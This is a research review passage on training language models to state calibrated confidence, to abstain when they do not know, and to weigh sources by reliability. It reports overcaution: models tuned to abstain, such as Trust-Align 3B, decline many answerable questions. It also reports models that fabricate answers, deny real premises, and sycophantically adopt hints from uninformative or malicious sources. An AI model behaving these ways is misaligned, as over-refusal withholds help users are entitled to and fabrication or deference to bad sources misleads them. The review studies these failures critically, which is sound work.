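Damani and colleagues offer three hypotheses for why RLCR generalizes better than the alternatives. First, writing an analysis of its uncertainty may let the model reconsider its confidence. Second, the model keeps getting better at the task during training, so its confidence has to keep adjusting, which may teach it a more robust way to estimate confidence than fixed targets would. Third, the same model produces and rates the answer, so the rating can draw on the same internal representations.

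They tested how much the written analysis contributes. When they told the RLCR model to leave it out, ECE on the other sets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, still far below the 0.46 of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they asked that model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE fell only to 0.39. So the analysis helps a little, but most of the improvement comes from the reward. They did not test the other two hypotheses separately.

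### Confidence values that a model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward a confidence level if the model outputs it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three recent models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses and favoured the same few high values whether their answers were right or wrong.

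A model is slow to learn to use confidence values that it rarely states. Suppose it states confidence value i with probability πᵢ. Let uᵢ be the average reward for stating that value and J the average reward over all values. Training changes the model's tendency to state value i in proportion to πᵢ(uᵢ − J). If the model says "20%" once in a thousand responses, the difference in reward is multiplied by 0.001, however much better "20%" would have been.

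After RLCR training on mathematics, one of the models was 39% less accurate on a hard test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10% lower. The reward had made its usual confidence more reasonable, but its confidence still changed little with difficulty.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They collect 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is correct and 0% if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. Each target value appears equally often in the training set, so the model also trains on stating low and middling confidence. It learns the confidence target from every response but learns the reasoning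 only from correct ones.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and tested it on eight mathematical benchmarks and eight others, mostly about facts and reading.

| | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.344 | 0.469 | 0.719 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.799 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.824 | 0.694 |
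| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

In mathematics, CalibSFT alone improved both ECE and the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Outside mathematics, it nearly halved ECE but made the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement in ECE must have come from lower confidence in general.

Training with RLCR after CalibSFT reversed the damage and gave the best results on every measure. Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated this with four other reinforcement learning methods, and starting from CalibSFT improved ECE and AUROC for all of them, both in mathematics and in other domains. Teaching the model to use the whole confidence scale seems to be a useful first step, as long as further training follows.

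### Objections to the Brier reward

Other researchers have had worse results with RLCR. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used it to train another 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then tested the model on difficult science questions and logic puzzles. The model's ECE was 0.562 on the science questions and 0.404 on the puzzles, all of it due to overconfidence. It got 38% of the science questions right, with an average stated confidence of about 94%.

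They also object to the reward itself. When they varied the weight on the Brier score, the model became better calibrated but less accurate, or the reverse, and did not consistently improve in both. They think training the model to match its confidence to the outcome of every answer gives it a noisy target that interferes with learning to reason. They prefer to reward it for a larger gap in confidence between the promising and unpromising stages of a solution.

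Their method achieved an ECE of 0.102 on the science questions and 0.145 on the puzzles, but the comparison with RLCR is misleading. RLCR's scores use the confidence the model states in words, while theirs use a small network that reads the model's internal activity. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.110 and 0.154 with the same kind of network, so almost all of their advantage over RLCR comes from how they measure confidence, not from the new reward.

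Researchers also disagree about whether RLCR makes models less accurate. Damani's group found that it lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on HotpotQA and almost not at all in mathematics. In the CalibSFT experiments, RLCR was slightly more accurate in mathematics than ordinary reinforcement learning. But Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained the same Qwen3-8B model and found that RLCR lowered its accuracy on mathematical problems by ten points. The loss evidently depends on details of the training, so a developer can't assume it will be small.

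### Leaving confidence to a separate predictor

Ni and colleagues conclude that one model should not have to learn both jobs through the same reward. They train the model on mathematics in the ordinary way and save its internal activity for each response, along with whether the answer was right. A small separate network, CoCal, then learns to predict correctness from that activity, without influencing the model.

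They tested the network on five sets of factual questions, which have little in common with the mathematics it had learned from.

| | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.638 | 0.580 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| Separate network, trained on the finished model's answers | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| CoCal | 0.104 | 0.726 |
| Agreement between ten answers | 0.322 | 0.739 |

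CoCal's two scores come from different versions of the network, and its ECE probably makes it look better calibrated than it is. The version with the best ECE learned from targets that were too low. The target was 0 for a wrong answer and the model's success rate on the question for a right one, so a question the model gets right 60% of the time has an average target of about 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. A predictor with this bias will look well calibrated on harder questions, and the model got only 31% of the factual questions right, compared with 64% in mathematics. The AUROC of 0.726, which comes from the version trained only on whether answers were right or wrong, is better evidence that something useful carried over.

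CoCal is also relevant to the two hypotheses that Damani's group did not test. It learned from answers the model gave throughout training, including early failures. An otherwise identical network (third row of the table) learned from the same number of answers, all from the finished model, and transferred less well. This supports the idea that it helps to learn about confidence while the model's ability is changing.

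CoCal rates answers separately from solving the problem and beats RLCR, which is evidence against the idea that the same model should do both. But CoCal reads the internal activity that produced the answer, so access to the model's internal representations may still matter. That access isn't enough by itself, since a much simpler readout of internal activity tried by Damani's group had an AUROC of only 0.53 on new sets of questions.

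The drawback of CoCal for someone who wants a more skeptical model is that the model's answer still states 95% confidence. The developer has to display the second number or use it to decide when the model should look something up, and both require access to the model's internals.

Asking the model each question ten times and measuring how often its answers agreed (last row of the table) gave the best AUROC, with no confidence training. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones in a new domain better than any of the trained methods in this comparison. However, it takes almost nine times as long as asking once, and the agreement rate overstates the chance of being right.

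### New words for the same judgement

Although trained confidence failed to transfer between rating and comparing, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *ConfTuner* that it can transfer across some changes of format. They fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to state their confidence as a percentage, using only 2,000 HotpotQA questions.

ConfTuner trains a model with the Brier score, without reinforcement learning. Just before the model writes its confidence, it assigns a probability wᵢ to each number i from 0 to 100. Training minimizes the average Brier score over those numbers, Σ wᵢ(1[correct] − i/100)². Suppose the model has given a wrong answer and is equally likely to say 10% or 90%. Its score is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41, and shifting probability from 90% to 10% reduces it. Over many questions, the model scores best by stating the number closest to its true chance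 of being right. The method requires only a label for whether each answer was right, so researchers don't have to sample ten or fifty answers to construct a target.

Li and colleagues then asked the trained models to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage. Trained Llama-3.1-8B had an average AUROC of 0.65 across five question sets in this format, compared with 0.67 for percentages and 0.57 for the untrained model using the same three words. When the trained model expressed its uncertainty in its own words and GPT-4o converted phrases such as "I'm fairly certain" into percentages, AUROC was 0.68.

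Changing the wording therefore reduced transfer only slightly, while changing the task from rating to comparing eliminated it. In the ConfTuner tests, the model still judged a single answer it had just given, whereas the comparison task required a different judgement at a different moment. The prediction that a new task reduces transfer more than a new topic holds for tasks that require a new judgement, but probably not for tasks that only change the wording.

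### Mathematics or facts as training material

ConfTuner and the method that Steyvers's group used both rely on supervised fine-tuning, and both improved discrimination in new subjects. Wang, Luo and colleagues interpret CalibSFT's loss of discrimination outside mathematics as a general weakness of supervised fine-tuning, but the training material may matter more. The table shows how much each method improved AUROC over the untrained model.

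| Method and experiment | Trained on | Gain on trained material | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | +0.15 | +0.14 |
| ConfTuner with Llama, Li and colleagues | HotpotQA | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| ConfTuner with Qwen, Li and colleagues | HotpotQA | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| ConfTuner with Ministral, Li and colleagues | HotpotQA | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Consistency targets, Steyvers and colleagues | Academic subjects, mathematics, trivia | +0.17 | +0.05 |
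| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| RLCR, Wang, Luo and colleagues | Mathematics | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| RLCR, Ni and colleagues | Mathematics | +0.23 | +0.09 |
| CalibSFT, Wang, Luo and colleagues | Mathematics | +0.08 | −0.05 |

With one exception, models trained on HotpotQA kept most of their gain in new subjects or improved more there. Models trained on mathematics lost a good part of theirs every time. The tests don't all cover the same subjects, and some include trivia questions, which are more like HotpotQA than like mathematics. This similarity can't explain the whole difference, because ConfTuner raised Llama's AUROC on school mathematics from 0.50 to 0.70 after training on HotpotQA alone. The fairest comparison is within Damani's experiments, which trained the same model by the same method on each kind of material. The gain in other subjects was twice as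 large after training on HotpotQA as after training on mathematics.

One plausible reason is that a model can look back over a mathematical calculation and lower its confidence if a step looks wrong or the result doesn't fit. Other subjects lack this clue. When a model recalls who wrote a book, for example, there is no calculation to check, so a model that has learned to rely on such checks has little basis for judging its confidence. HotpotQA requires the model to judge whether it has the facts it needs, which it also has to do in almost any other subject.

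If this is right, mathematics may be the most convenient material for teaching a model to state its confidence but also some of the least transferable. Much of reinforcement learning uses mathematics because a program can mark the answers automatically.

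## Training a model to say it does not know

A model that states 40% confidence in an answer leaves the user to decide whether to rely on it. Developers can also train a model to say "I don't know" when its confidence is too low. Training might give the model 1 point for a right answer, deduct k points for a wrong one and give nothing for "I don't know". The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 0.75 when k is 3. The penalty should be larger when a mistake would do more harm. In a pub quiz, k is zero, so any guess is worth making. For a drug dose, k might be 99, so the model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

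The rule determines what a model should do with p, but the model still has to estimate p. If the health-trained model also trains on medical questions and mostly fails the ones about rare diseases, it could learn to decline either when it can't recall an answer or when a question names a rare disease. As with the supplement advertisements, the difference shows only on new material. Asked who taught at a village school in 1911, a model that learned to decline when it can't recall an answer would decline, but one that learned to decline questions about rare diseases would make up a name, because the question doesn't mention a disease.

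### When training rewards every guess

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. This sets k to zero, so a guess can gain points but never lose them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured the likely result using more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out an essential fact, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine.

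Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with versions that lacked reasoning training. The training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason for longer generally reduced abstention further. The researchers also tested each stage of training separately in another family of models, and found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced abstention.

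The 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and all the models in the benchmark's original tests are now old, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, some of them from 2026, on 1,000 questions about the video game *Minecraft*. Of these, 700 had answers in the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and 300 were about things the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armour.

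A model with no information about copper horse armour should say so. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B instead said that the item was not part of the game and therefore gave no protection. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as a failure, because the model had no basis for claiming that the item didn't exist. ChatGPT made the same mistake when it denied that Maduro had been captured.

Models correctly abstained on 17% of the unanswerable questions when they had only their own knowledge, and on 56% when they also saw five passages from the old wiki. Letting them request more passages reduced the abstention rate on these questions to 46% and hardly improved their accuracy on answerable ones. Neither newer nor larger models were reliably better at abstaining.

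Thakur and colleagues also switched reasoning on and off in 13 models. Without the wiki passages, reasoning significantly reduced correct abstention in eight, by 14 percentage points on average, and did not significantly increase it in any. Most of the lost abstentions became premise denials. The result changes if denials count as abstentions, so reasoning may affect how models respond to an unfamiliar item more than whether they detect that it is unfamiliar.

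### Building examples from a model's own mistakes

The most common remedy is refusal-aware tuning, which uses the model's own performance to decide which questions it should decline:

1. Ask the model a large set of questions with known answers.
2. Label each question as known if the model gets it right and unknown if it doesn't.
3. Keep the correct answer as the target for known questions, and make "I don't know" the target for unknown ones.
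4. Fine-tune the model on all of these targets.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced an early version in *R-Tuning* (2023). They kept the correct answer in both groups and added "I am sure" or "I am unsure" after it. They concluded that refusing is a "meta-skill" that doesn't depend on the task, which would make transfer between domains much more likely.

The R-Tuning paper gives thin evidence that the skill is independent of the task. The researchers scored models by average precision, which is high when the answers a model is most confident in tend to be right. When they trained on half the subjects in a dataset and tested on the other half, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and clearly lost one of the others, 74.6 to 78.1. R-Tuning also beat ordinary fine-tuning when they trained models on a mix of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, but one new dataset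 isn't enough to show that the skill carries over to any task.

An, Lou and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Purging the Gray Zone*. They trained two newer models on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, and tested them on three other sets: Google searches, school science and obscure facts. The reliability score, out of 100, combines how well a model answers questions within its knowledge and how well it declines the rest. The table compares R-Tuning with simply telling the model to abstain when uncertain.

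| Model and method | TriviaQA (trained) | Google searches | School science | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, instruction only | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| Llama3-8B, R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, instruction only | 63.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Tuning | 75.0 | 58.7 | 59.3 | 21.0 |

Scores can only be compared within a column, because the model can answer far fewer of the questions about obscure facts. R-Tuning clearly outperformed the instruction on TriviaQA, but its advantage almost disappeared on the new sets, except for Llama on school science, where the instruction alone hardly worked. All four sets ask short factual questions, so a universal skill should have carried over easily.

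### Why tuned models decline too much

Refusal-aware tuning also makes models decline questions they could have answered. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites a drop in accuracy after standard refusal-aware tuning, from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 25% to 16% on Google searches.

Some of that loss is reasonable. If a model has a 40% chance of answering each question in a group correctly, and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, it should decline the whole group, giving up the 40% it would have got right. But Zhu and colleagues identify two faults in the training data that make models decline more often than they should.

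They call the first a static conflict. Suppose a model is vaguely familiar with two minor rivers. It guesses the source of one correctly and gets the other wrong. It is then trained to answer the first question and say "I don't know" to the second, although it represents the two questions almost identically. A model trained on many such pairs can learn to decline questions whose answers it knows, because they resemble questions labeled "I don't know".

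A dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while the labels stay the same. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. Afterward, the model gave the correct option a higher probability on 69% of the other questions, where that probability had been below 50%. Refusal-aware tuning would still teach the model to say "I don't know" to many of these questions, even after it had become able to answer them.

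To reduce both conflicts, Zhu and colleagues select known questions that the model answers consistently and unknown ones where its answers vary. They also drop unknown questions on which the model improves during trial fine-tuning. An and colleagues use a simpler filter. They train a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether it can answer a question, then keep only the quarter of the training questions where the prediction is clearest.

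With this filter, Llama's reliability score rose by 3 points on TriviaQA and by about 5 on each of the three new sets. Qwen gained about 3 points on TriviaQA and on Google searches, but less than 1 on the other two. Contradictory labels therefore explain part of the poor transfer, at least in Llama, but most of it remained after the filter removed them.

### Rewarding the model for finding what is missing

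Some questions are impossible for anyone to answer. *Abstain-R1* describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to decline such questions and explain what is wrong with them. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples from mathematics, medicine, ethics, general knowledge and other subjects. They then used reinforcement learning on math problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable.

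| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or unsupported answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the correct reason | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong reason | −1 | 0.3 |

The model also earned a point for following the required format, whether it answered or declined.

Unlike the simple rule, this reward discourages the model from admitting gaps in its knowledge. If a question is answerable but the model has no idea of the answer, a wild guess scores 0 and an honest "I don't know" loses a point. Declining scores better on average only if the question itself is likely to be faulty, so the reward trains the model to notice faulty questions. Suppose the model would have a 50% chance of being right if the question is answerable, and can explain the fault if it isn't. It should then decline only when it is more than 60% sure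 that the question is unanswerable.

The penalty for declining answerable questions reduced the share of them that the model declined from 36% to 20%, but it also reduced the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 82% to 68%. When trained without unanswerable questions, the model declined only 4% of them, as one would expect when guessing is not penalized.

To see whether the model had learned when to refuse, and not just to refuse more often, we can count correct refusals as hits and refusals of answerable questions as false alarms. We can then calculate d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes questions it should refuse from answerable ones.

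| Test | Correct refusals | False refusals | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the same sources as the training | 9% → 68% | 19% → 20% | −0.43 → 1.30 |
| Facts about well-known and obscure people and things | 36% → 61% | 9% → 12% | 1.00 → 1.44 |
| Academic subjects | 15% → 15% | 5% → 3% | 0.65 → 0.89 |
| Carnatic music | 40% → 46% | 35% → 39% | 0.11 → 0.17 |

Carnatic music is a classical tradition of southern India, and the questions about it concern details that rarely appear in a model's training data. The model had seen none of these questions, and after the training it declined more of the unanswerable ones, which *Abstain-R1* presents as evidence of transfer. But it also declined more of the answerable ones and could barely tell the two apart before or after the training, so the training mostly made it more likely to decline questions about this music.

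The improvement on general facts is more encouraging, although the first stage of training had included general knowledge. Discrimination improved most on familiar material and least on the most specialised, which fits the prediction that transfer weakens with distance. The reward may also have contributed to the poor result on music, where a model needs to recognise when it does not know the answer.

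### Training on one unanswerable problem

The most surprising evidence for transfer comes from *AbstentionOPSD*, in which Li and Gu (2026) trained models on a single problem. In it, the price of a payphone call drops to $0.20 per minute after 16 minutes, and the model has to give the cost of a 36-minute call without being told the price of the first 16 minutes.

The model learned from a copy of itself. The copy had an instruction to answer if the information was sufficient and abstain if it wasn't, while the model in training saw only the problem. The model wrote out 32 attempts, and training pushed its choice of each next word towards the choice the copy would have made. The quantity to minimise was the average, over all the words in an attempt, of

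Σ π(v) log [π(v)/π′(v)]

where π(v) is the probability that the model gives to a word v, π′(v) is the probability that the copy gives to it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of going on to invent a price and a 10% chance of stopping, while the copy has a 20% chance of inventing one and an 80% chance of stopping. The sum is then about 1.15. If the two agree, as they mostly do on an answerable problem, the sum is close to zero and there is little to learn. Li and Gu repeated this for ten updates, and at no point did they tell the model whether the problem had an answer.

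They then tested Qwen3-4B on 744 questions from mathematics, history and graduate-level science.

| Qwen3-4B | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Got answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| Instruction only | 74.8% | 0.6% | 90.3% |
| Trained on 1,120 mathematical problems | 76.7% | 0.9% | 90.0% |
| Trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 3.2% | 87.1% |

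An 8-billion-parameter model improved about as much. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from declining 54% of the unanswerable questions to 64%.

Control experiments show that the model had learned more than to be wary of arithmetic. When Li and Gu restored the missing price and trained on the complete problem, the model declined no more unanswerable questions than before. When they trained it on vague questions without numbers, such as which item belongs at the top of an unexplained ranking, it declined 77% of unanswerable questions on average. But training on two intricate puzzles had almost no effect, because even the copy with the instruction didn't clearly recognise them as unanswerable.

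It's less clear that the model got better at judging which questions to decline. With the standard correction for a count of zero, d′ was about 2.9 both before and after training on the payphone problem, and about 3.1 with the instruction alone. These estimates are rough because the trained model wrongly declined only 11 questions, but they suggest that training lowered the model's threshold for declining without changing how well it judged which questions to decline. Li and Gu also interpret the result as a change in a general threshold.

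Their study of the model's reasoning supports this. Before training, Qwen3-4B identified the fault in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer in 43% of those cases. After training, it did so in 4.5%. The model could already detect most of the faults and had to learn to decline when it did. Shifting its threshold for declining was useful here because it had answered more than half of the unanswerable questions and had never wrongly declined an answerable one. The same shift could harm a model that already declines too often.

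The test was also closer to the training than its range of subjects suggests. The unanswerable history and science questions came from AbstentionBench, which made them by deleting the context before the final question. The payphone problem also leaves out necessary information, whereas a question about a village schoolteacher is complete but asks for something the model doesn't remember. Li and Gu acknowledge that their method relies on the model's ability to notice the problem when told to look for it. They also found that longer training made models wrongly decline more hard science questions, where not knowing the answer can resemble a missing premise.

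### When the judgement stays with its training set

Training a model on questions labelled as answerable or unanswerable can have the opposite result. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to say whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. They trained it on one of four datasets at a time and tested it on all four.

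The fine-tuned models were right 91% of the time on new questions from the dataset they had trained on, but 69% of the time on the other datasets. The original model was right 71% of the time. In the most extreme case, a fine-tuned model scored 99.7% on its own dataset and between 57% and 69% on the other three. The task and the wording of the instruction stayed the same, so the models must have learned features of each dataset that had little to do with whether the passage was sufficient. A fixed measure of the model's internal activity lost only 2 points when transferred.

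Part of that contrast may come from how the threshold was set. Luo, He and colleagues reset the internal measure's threshold for each new dataset, using the fact that exactly half the questions were answerable. They did not adjust the fine-tuned models, which may have kept some ability to rank the passages but applied the wrong threshold. Accuracy alone can't show how much of that ability remained.

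In the payphone experiment, the model learned to be willing to decline, and this carried over to new subjects. Luo, He and colleagues trained a model to judge passages, an ability that mostly did not carry over. Dong's group found the same contrast when they trained a model's threshold for declining and its discrimination separately on questions about using tools.

These experiments provide little evidence on the prediction that varied practice widens transfer. Training on one problem worked better than training on 1,120, but all 1,120 were mathematical, so the larger set added practice without much variety. Luo, He and colleagues never combined their datasets. Zhang and colleagues did train on a mixture of datasets in R-Tuning, but they tested the effect of that training on only one new dataset.

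### Better judgement or a trade-off?

Thakur and colleagues used their *Minecraft* questions to test three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain, including Abstain-R1. All three correctly declined to answer more often than the models they were built from, but they also attempted fewer answerable questions.

The clearest example is Trust-Align 3B, which was trained from the same Qwen model as Abstain-R1. Given five wiki passages, the original model correctly abstained on 35.7% of the unanswerable questions and Trust-Align 3B on 89.3%. But Trust-Align 3B attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. The wiki search had missed the relevant passage for 9% of the answerable questions, so Trust-Align 3B was right to decline some of them. It declined many others without good reason, and other models answered many of those correctly.

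Thakur and colleagues plotted how often each model correctly abstained against how often it attempted answerable questions. At any given rate of attempting answers, the three fine-tuned models correctly abstained about as often as the best models without this training. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning moved the models along the trade-off without improving it.

This is the strongest evidence here against the claim that abstention training gives a model a general sense of what it knows. It comes from one video game and three models with at most 7 billion parameters, so a larger model or a better method might do better. Being on the line is also respectable for models this small, and a developer who needs a very cautious model may accept the tradeoff. But reporting only the rise from 36% to 89% would badly mislead anyone who wanted a useful assistant.

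Counting refusals can also overstate how well a model recognizes missing evidence. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked models about pictures that didn't contain the answer. Fine-tuning increased refusals more than instructions did, but some of the resulting responses were worded as refusals and still attempted an answer. Telling one small model to refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones as usual increased refusals by 10 to 13 percentage points, even though every question was harmless. The reason for this increase was unrelated to the missing evidence.

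### Losing abstention in later training

A model that abstains well may stop doing so after further fine-tuning. Companies often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job, usually on questions with answers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned a Llama model on answerable questions from HotpotQA and found that it became much more likely to make up answers to unanswerable questions of other kinds.

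The model still had the underlying information. A simple classifier could detect from the model's internal activity whether a question had a false premise, even when the researchers had built the classifier using the original model. Retraining on examples of honest refusals restored much of the lost behaviour within 60 updates.

Shi and colleagues propose a more targeted repair. They look for groups of weights that matter for admitting ignorance, matter little for the new task, and changed a lot during fine-tuning. They restore these weights to their original values, then adjust them slightly to work with the rest of the model. By their measure, this recovers 33% of the lost honesty.

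The table shows averages over the five tests of abstention. The F1 score combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. The refusal gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model declines unanswerable and answerable questions.

| Llama model | F1 score | Refusal gap | Accuracy on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
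| After fine-tuning on HotpotQA | 52 | 31 | 30.7% |
| Then refusal-aware tuning | 71 | 33 | 27.1% |
| Or restoring the original weights | 73 | 43 | 30.3% |

The two repairs do almost equally well on F1, but a model can score 67 on F1 by declining every question if half of them are unanswerable. Refusal-aware tuning raised F1 by 19 points and the refusal gap by only 2, so the model was mostly declining more questions of both kinds. Restoring the weights widened the gap by 12 points with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA, but on questions with false premises the gap narrowed from 23 points to 18.

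Developers could also try to prevent the loss by changing the fine-tuning data. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, estimated which training examples had the most influence on abstention and rewrote the responses in 2.5% of the data. Replacing those responses with refusals made four models decline more unanswerable questions, and replacing them with attempts to answer made the models decline fewer. Deleting the influential examples or giving them more weight had no consistent effect. The main results cover only unanswerable questions, so they show that rewriting a small share of examples can change how often a model declines, but they don't show whether the model declines the right questions.

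## Training a model to distrust sources

Learning to say "I don't know" would not help a model catch a forged citation, because someone else has already supplied the answer and the model has to decide how much to trust that person.

Bayes' rule gives an exact answer if the model knows how often the source is right. Suppose a model is 80% sure that a yes-or-no claim is true, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a source says the claim is false. If the source is right with probability r, whether the claim is true or false, then

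new odds = old odds × (1 − r)/r

| How often the source is right | Odds after the denial | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 60% | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| 50% (a coin-flipper) | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A denial from a source that answers by coin flip should not change the model's confidence in a claim, but a denial from a source that is usually wrong is useful because it should raise that confidence.

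The same rule applies to astonishing news. Suppose a model puts the chance that a foreign army seized a head of state last night at 1 in 1,000. A report from an outlet that is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds by 19, which raises the chance to only about 2%. Three such reports raise it to 87%, provided the outlets didn't copy each other. A serious newspaper invents a raid far less than 5% of the time, so even one report from it should multiply the odds by much more than 19. A model that gives the story a low probability should look for a second outlet before denying it.

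To follow the rule, a model has to estimate r and then apply it. Models have trouble with both.

### Taking a dog's advice

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested the second step almost directly. They gave small models four-option multiple-choice questions and added a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (B)." They sampled hundreds of answers to each question with and without the hint to measure how much it changed the probability of B.

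In Qwen and Gemma models, the dog's opinion multiplied the odds of the suggested answer by at least seven on average, enough to raise an option's probability from 25% to 71%. A friend's opinion had nearly the same effect, and a professor's had a somewhat larger one.

They then stated the source's accuracy in the prompt. With four options, a source that is right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong option at random should change the log-odds of its answer by log(3r/(1 − r)). This change is zero when r is 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, and negative when r is lower. Both models moved towards the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or zero. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 361, but it multiplied them by about 4 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma.

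A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still had a small positive effect, equivalent to moving an option from 25% to 34%. Yet when told that a professor thought the answer was *not* B, both models moved away from B. They responded to a direct denial but didn't treat a suggestion from a source with a terrible record as evidence against the suggested answer.

These models have only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones do better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on questions they could answer correctly. The models adopted a source's wrong answer more often when the source was described as more accurate. They were right to give such sources more weight, but the result doesn't show that they changed their answers by the right amount.

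Training may partly explain the dog's influence. Guo and colleagues taught a very small model to ignore an uninformative source, then rewarded it for choosing the suggested answer no matter which source suggested it. The model began to follow the uninformative source too. Human raters who prefer agreeable answers could teach a chatbot the same habit, but this toy experiment can't show that they did.

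### Rating a source without using the rating

Real sources don't come with a stated accuracy. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a benchmark that tests how models respond to claims attributed to real news outlets. A model first answers a numerical question, such as how many pupils there were per teacher in Haiti in 1984. It is then told that a named outlet gave a certain figure, which is either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. The 132 outlets vary in reliability and fame.

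Across 13 models and about 670,000 trials, an outlet's reliability barely correlated with how far the models changed their answers (0.03, compared with 0.07 for the outlet's popularity). Newer and larger models were better at accepting figures that brought their answers closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

We shouldn't expect a correlation near 1, because the models kept their original answer in almost half the trials, and a model with good reason to be sure of its answer should keep it even when an excellent newspaper disagrees. But this doesn't explain why the correlation was so close to zero, or why the models gave more weight to a source's fame than to its reliability.

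In one version of the prompt, models had to rate the outlet's reliability before reconsidering their answers. Their ratings were moderately accurate, correlating at 0.41 with the outlets' real reliability. The changes in their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so models do use a rating to some extent once they have written it down. But the correlation between those changes and the outlets' real reliability rose only to 0.09, because the ratings were imperfect and the models applied them imperfectly.

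Ashkinaze and colleagues left fine-tuning to future work and released about 280,000 questions for it. Anyone who trains on them should make reliable outlets right more often than unreliable ones. In the experiment, both were right equally often, because the researchers varied reliability and correctness separately to measure their effects. A model rewarded for correct answers on such trials would learn that the source doesn't matter.

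In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) made the differences between sources much more obvious. They had GPT-4o write documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of sources such as encyclopedias, newspapers, anonymous forums and fan fiction. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an institute's budget as $11 billion, and a character in a short story remembers it as $9.5 billion. In their prompts, the researchers told models to disregard untrustworthy sources.

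When a good and a bad source contradicted each other, the best models usually chose the good one. When the only relevant source was a bad one, the correct response was to abstain, and every model failed more than 35% of the time. Most repeated the fiction nearly every time, though all the models could identify the better sources when asked. Models trained to reason did better than others, but larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family.

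The models in that test, such as OpenAI's o3, are now old, but the difference between the tasks still shows that a model can rank sources well without having a minimum standard for believing one. Training it only to choose the better of two sources would not fix that problem.

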